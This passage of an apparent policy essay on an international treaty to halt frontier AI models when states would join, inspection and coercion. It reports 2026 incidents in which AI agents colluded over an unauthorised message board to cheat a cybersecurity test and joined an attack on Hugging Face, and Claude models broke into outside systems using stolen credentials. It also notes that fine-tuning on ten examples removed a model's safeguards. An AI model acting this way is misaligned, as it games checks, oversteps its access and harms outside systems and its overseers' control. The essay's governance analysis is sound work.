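Countries lost no exports by giving up the bomb, but they may lose many by giving up frontier AI, which makes V larger. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the halt on superintelligence, expects companies outside an agreement to undercut those inside because they would not bear the cost of complying. Companies on both sides would then lobby their governments against joining. The team proposes banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out. This penalty would be severe if the United States and China both imposed it, but mild otherwise.

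Hedging is also easier to combine with good behaviour. Canada and Finland both signed the September call. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), their ministers had already agreed to explore expanding access to computing and working together on frontier models. Both countries have good reasons for this and are doing nothing improper, but it raises q. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) goes further, arguing that middle powers could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their computing, data and talent. If that is right, several states have a better chance together than any has alone, and would want more in return for giving up that chance.

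A government that keeps chips as a hedge has to keep buying more, because chips wear out and go out of date. Researchers' skills last longer. The MIRI team worries that even a few researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement would add a lot to its ability to develop AI. The team proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work and forbidding citizens of member states, on pain of arrest, to help banned research anywhere. The NPT puts no such duty on individual physicists.

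For most countries, though, the realistic alternative to joining is to download somebody else's model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud computing regions, 30 of which offer the processors AI needs. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if rich countries restrict open-weight models and offer nothing instead, users will turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. As one piece of evidence, a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until American prosecutors broke it up. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, about 300 times as many as MIRI's draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. The case shows that people evade controls, but not that the controls made the world less safe, since the buyers would presumably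 have bought more chips if the trade had been legal.

Weak detection lowers C, the expected penalty, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance that others find out. In the example, a punishment of 50 and a 30% chance of discovery give a C of 15. If the chance is only 10%, C falls to 5 and the trust needed rises to 0.83.

Kamel gives the amounts of material that nuclear safeguards treat as significant, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, and notes that the equivalent amount of computing would keep changing as algorithms improve. Supporters of strict limits accept this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing. Each reduction would extend the rules to smaller data centres, which are more numerous and harder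 to find. Some dangerous steps need almost no computing. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Governments also disagree about the danger itself. Everyone who negotiated the NPT knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and AI has no comparable event. The If Anyone Builds It essay *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that a government which understood superintelligence would not want to build it, because it would kill its makers along with everyone else. If a government accepts that premise, V in the model is negative, and the state would join without any benefits or threats. The essay concedes that some state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of everyone dying. That gamble is still bad for any government that thinks extinction is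 more than 19 times as bad as the prize is good. Governments that race ahead probably think the risk is much smaller than 5%, or that a rival will take it anyway.

One of the people who investigated OpenAI's runaway agents in the summer of 2026 called the episode "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Governments drew different conclusions from such incidents. The leaders who signed the September call mentioned AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In the same week, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

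### Who would check the leaders

The serious loss-of-control incidents known from 2026 happened at the companies that an unequal regime would allow to continue. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

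Why, an excluded state may ask, should inspectors come to us?

The NPT exempts its nuclear-weapon states from mandatory inspections for the diversion of nuclear material to weapons because the treaty allows them to have weapons. That reason does not apply to AI inspections, which would also look for models that escape their developers' control. Permission to build a model does not prevent it from escaping, and the most capable models can do the most damage if they escape.

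Outside investigators examined both companies, but on terms the companies had agreed to. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that OpenAI limited the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research to the agents' conduct, and nearly all the data came from one week. The inquiry did not cover the agents' use of such message boards since May, their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after that week, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR (2026) adds that the company withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property, and that the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

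Anthropic gave METR wider access for an initial eight weeks, including access to employees who could share confidential information. Anthropic also revised its own account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and misread evidence in ways that suited their task. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the correction also shows how wrong a developer's first report can be.

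Both investigations were better than nothing, and Greenblatt calls OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent, but neither gave foreign governments a right to inspect. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that small states often have no chance to contribute to "the rules that affect them". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she also wanted any company selling models to her government to provide a "kill switch" so that the government could cut off access to them in an emergency. This would protect Barbados from a product it had bought, but would do little against an agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from a data centre abroad.

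Many excluded states are in effect asking for more inspection, as long as it starts with the leading AI states. Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI at the UN in September but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China had signed the September call for control of frontier AI when the Dutch government published it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

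The American companies have been more willing than their government to support international safeguards. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for safeguards, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted countries to work out how to verify what models can do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that the United States wanted its allies and partners to "share in the benefits" of AI but saw no reason for a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, 2026). For an excluded state weighing this offer, no treaty backs B, and t depends entirely on what the state thinks of the US government.

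The leaders can reply, with good reason, that a few developers under inspection may be easier to control than many. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, puts the number of organisations at the frontier at about two dozen, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade controls on China had to cover. Governments can summon the heads of two dozen organisations by name. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each developer has an independent 2% chance of a serious incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident that year is then about 38% with 24 developers and about 87% with 100.

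The incidents fit this reply better than they first appear to. They show that companies with plenty of money and skilled staff can lose control of their models, which is a reason to be wary of adding many developers with less of both. They don't show that American developers are more careless than others, because Anthropic found its fourth incident by looking through transcripts, and a developer that never looks has nothing to report. But the reply justifies having only a few developers only if somebody inspects them. It also gives no reason why those few should be American or Chinese, except that they were first to develop the technology.

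### Remedies and what they cost

Drafters could try several ways of winning over the excluded states. No government has tested any of them on frontier AI, so the effects described here are inferences from the model.

Inspecting every country would place almost no burden on most excluded states, because they have no frontier developer to inspect. It would also raise their trust by letting them see whether the leaders were keeping their promises. The leaders would bear nearly all the burden, since inspectors might leak trade secrets or even model weights. They would be tempted to offer something narrower, such as the pre-deployment testing proposed in the September call. Such testing would have missed the internal OpenAI model that, according to Greenblatt, produced most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%.

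The leading states could also accept duties that others can measure. A promise to supply a stated amount of computing each year, or to report every serious incident within three days, would leave much less room for argument than Article VI does. But a fixed number goes out of date, and a government can meet it while ignoring its purpose. The bigger problem is that the leading states may not sign, just as the superpowers would not accept Mexico's list of disarmament objectives in the NPT.

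If a state could enter the upper class by meeting safety standards, joining would no longer mean giving up V for good. For a state that thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of qualifying later, the value of joining rises by 10 and the trust it needs falls from 0.5 to 0.17. This remedy costs the leaders no money, but every successful applicant adds a frontier developer, which erodes the advantage of having only a few. The leaders would probably also write the standards, and could raise them whenever an unwelcome country came close to meeting them.

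An expiry date would restore the kind of leverage that NPT members gave up in 1995, because the leaders would have to keep enough promises to win a renewal. But all sides would start preparing for expiry well in advance by storing chips, training researchers and planning large training runs. Expiry may also help an excluded state less than it appears to, because a country that had abstained for ten years while the leaders advanced would have little chance of catching up once it was free to compete. An expiry date would protect such a country much better if the treaty also restrained the leaders.

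The most direct way to deal with distrust is to deliver benefits in advance, because a state doesn't have to trust others to provide what it already has. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of processors to give countries a basic level of computing power. In the example, suppose the leaders hand over 10 of the 30 at signing. A state that means to keep the bargain now compares 10 + 20 × t with 15, and joins if t is at least 0.25.

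The advance makes joining more attractive, but it also weakens the state's reason to obey afterwards, because the state keeps the first 10 whether it stays or leaves. Staying is then worth only the remaining 20 × t, while leaving is still worth 15, so the state keeps obeying only if t is at least 0.75. If the processors raise its chance of succeeding alone from 0.3 to 0.35, leaving is worth 20, and the state needs complete trust (t = 1) to stay.

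Leading states can offer excluded states benefits that can later be withdrawn, such as access to a supervised data centre. The MIRI team favours this kind of offer. But an excluded state has little reason to trust a benefit that a foreign government can withdraw. Providing benefits in frequent small instalments is probably the best compromise, since neither side would then lose much if the other defected. This would still require years of administration and steady funding from the leading states.

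### Enforcing the rule without consent

Threats can replace trust. In the example, a state that expects a penalty of 30 joins even if it thinks every promise is worthless. The MIRI team would start with import bans and withholding chips. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, the team would move on to sanctions, cyber operations and seizing or disabling hardware. The team thinks the milder measures would usually be enough, because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. If Anyone Builds It accepts military force as a last resort, even at the risk of war, and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

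The moral case for imposing a rule against superintelligence on states that have not agreed to it is stronger than critics tend to admit. A government may take risks with its own country, but it has no right to impose a serious risk of death on people in other countries. A town does not need a factory owner's consent to forbid him to poison the river. If the rule required every state's agreement, the most reckless government could block it and leave all the others in danger.

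This argument depends on how great the danger is, and it supports a rule that binds the enforcers too. MIRI's proposed halt would bind them on its central point, since American and Chinese companies would have to stop first. A club whose members kept building frontier models could not use the same argument unless it showed that its own work was much safer than an outsider's. After the incidents of 2026, its members could hardly expect other states to accept that without evidence.

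Coercion can also raise the penalty needed to secure obedience. A government under threat may decide that it needs its own AI for defence. If this raises V from 100 to 150, the penalty needed to secure obedience without trust rises from 30 to 45. Iranian politicians proposed leaving the NPT after the attacks on their country, although fear of further attacks seems to be one reason Iran has stayed. Pressure may raise q as well. The China Focus essay argues that American export controls made Chinese officials more determined to produce advanced technology at home, and the MIRI team concedes that research outside a coalition could, over many years, cancel the coalition's advantage in chips. A penalty large enough to make a country sign might therefore be too small to keep it from leaving ten years later.
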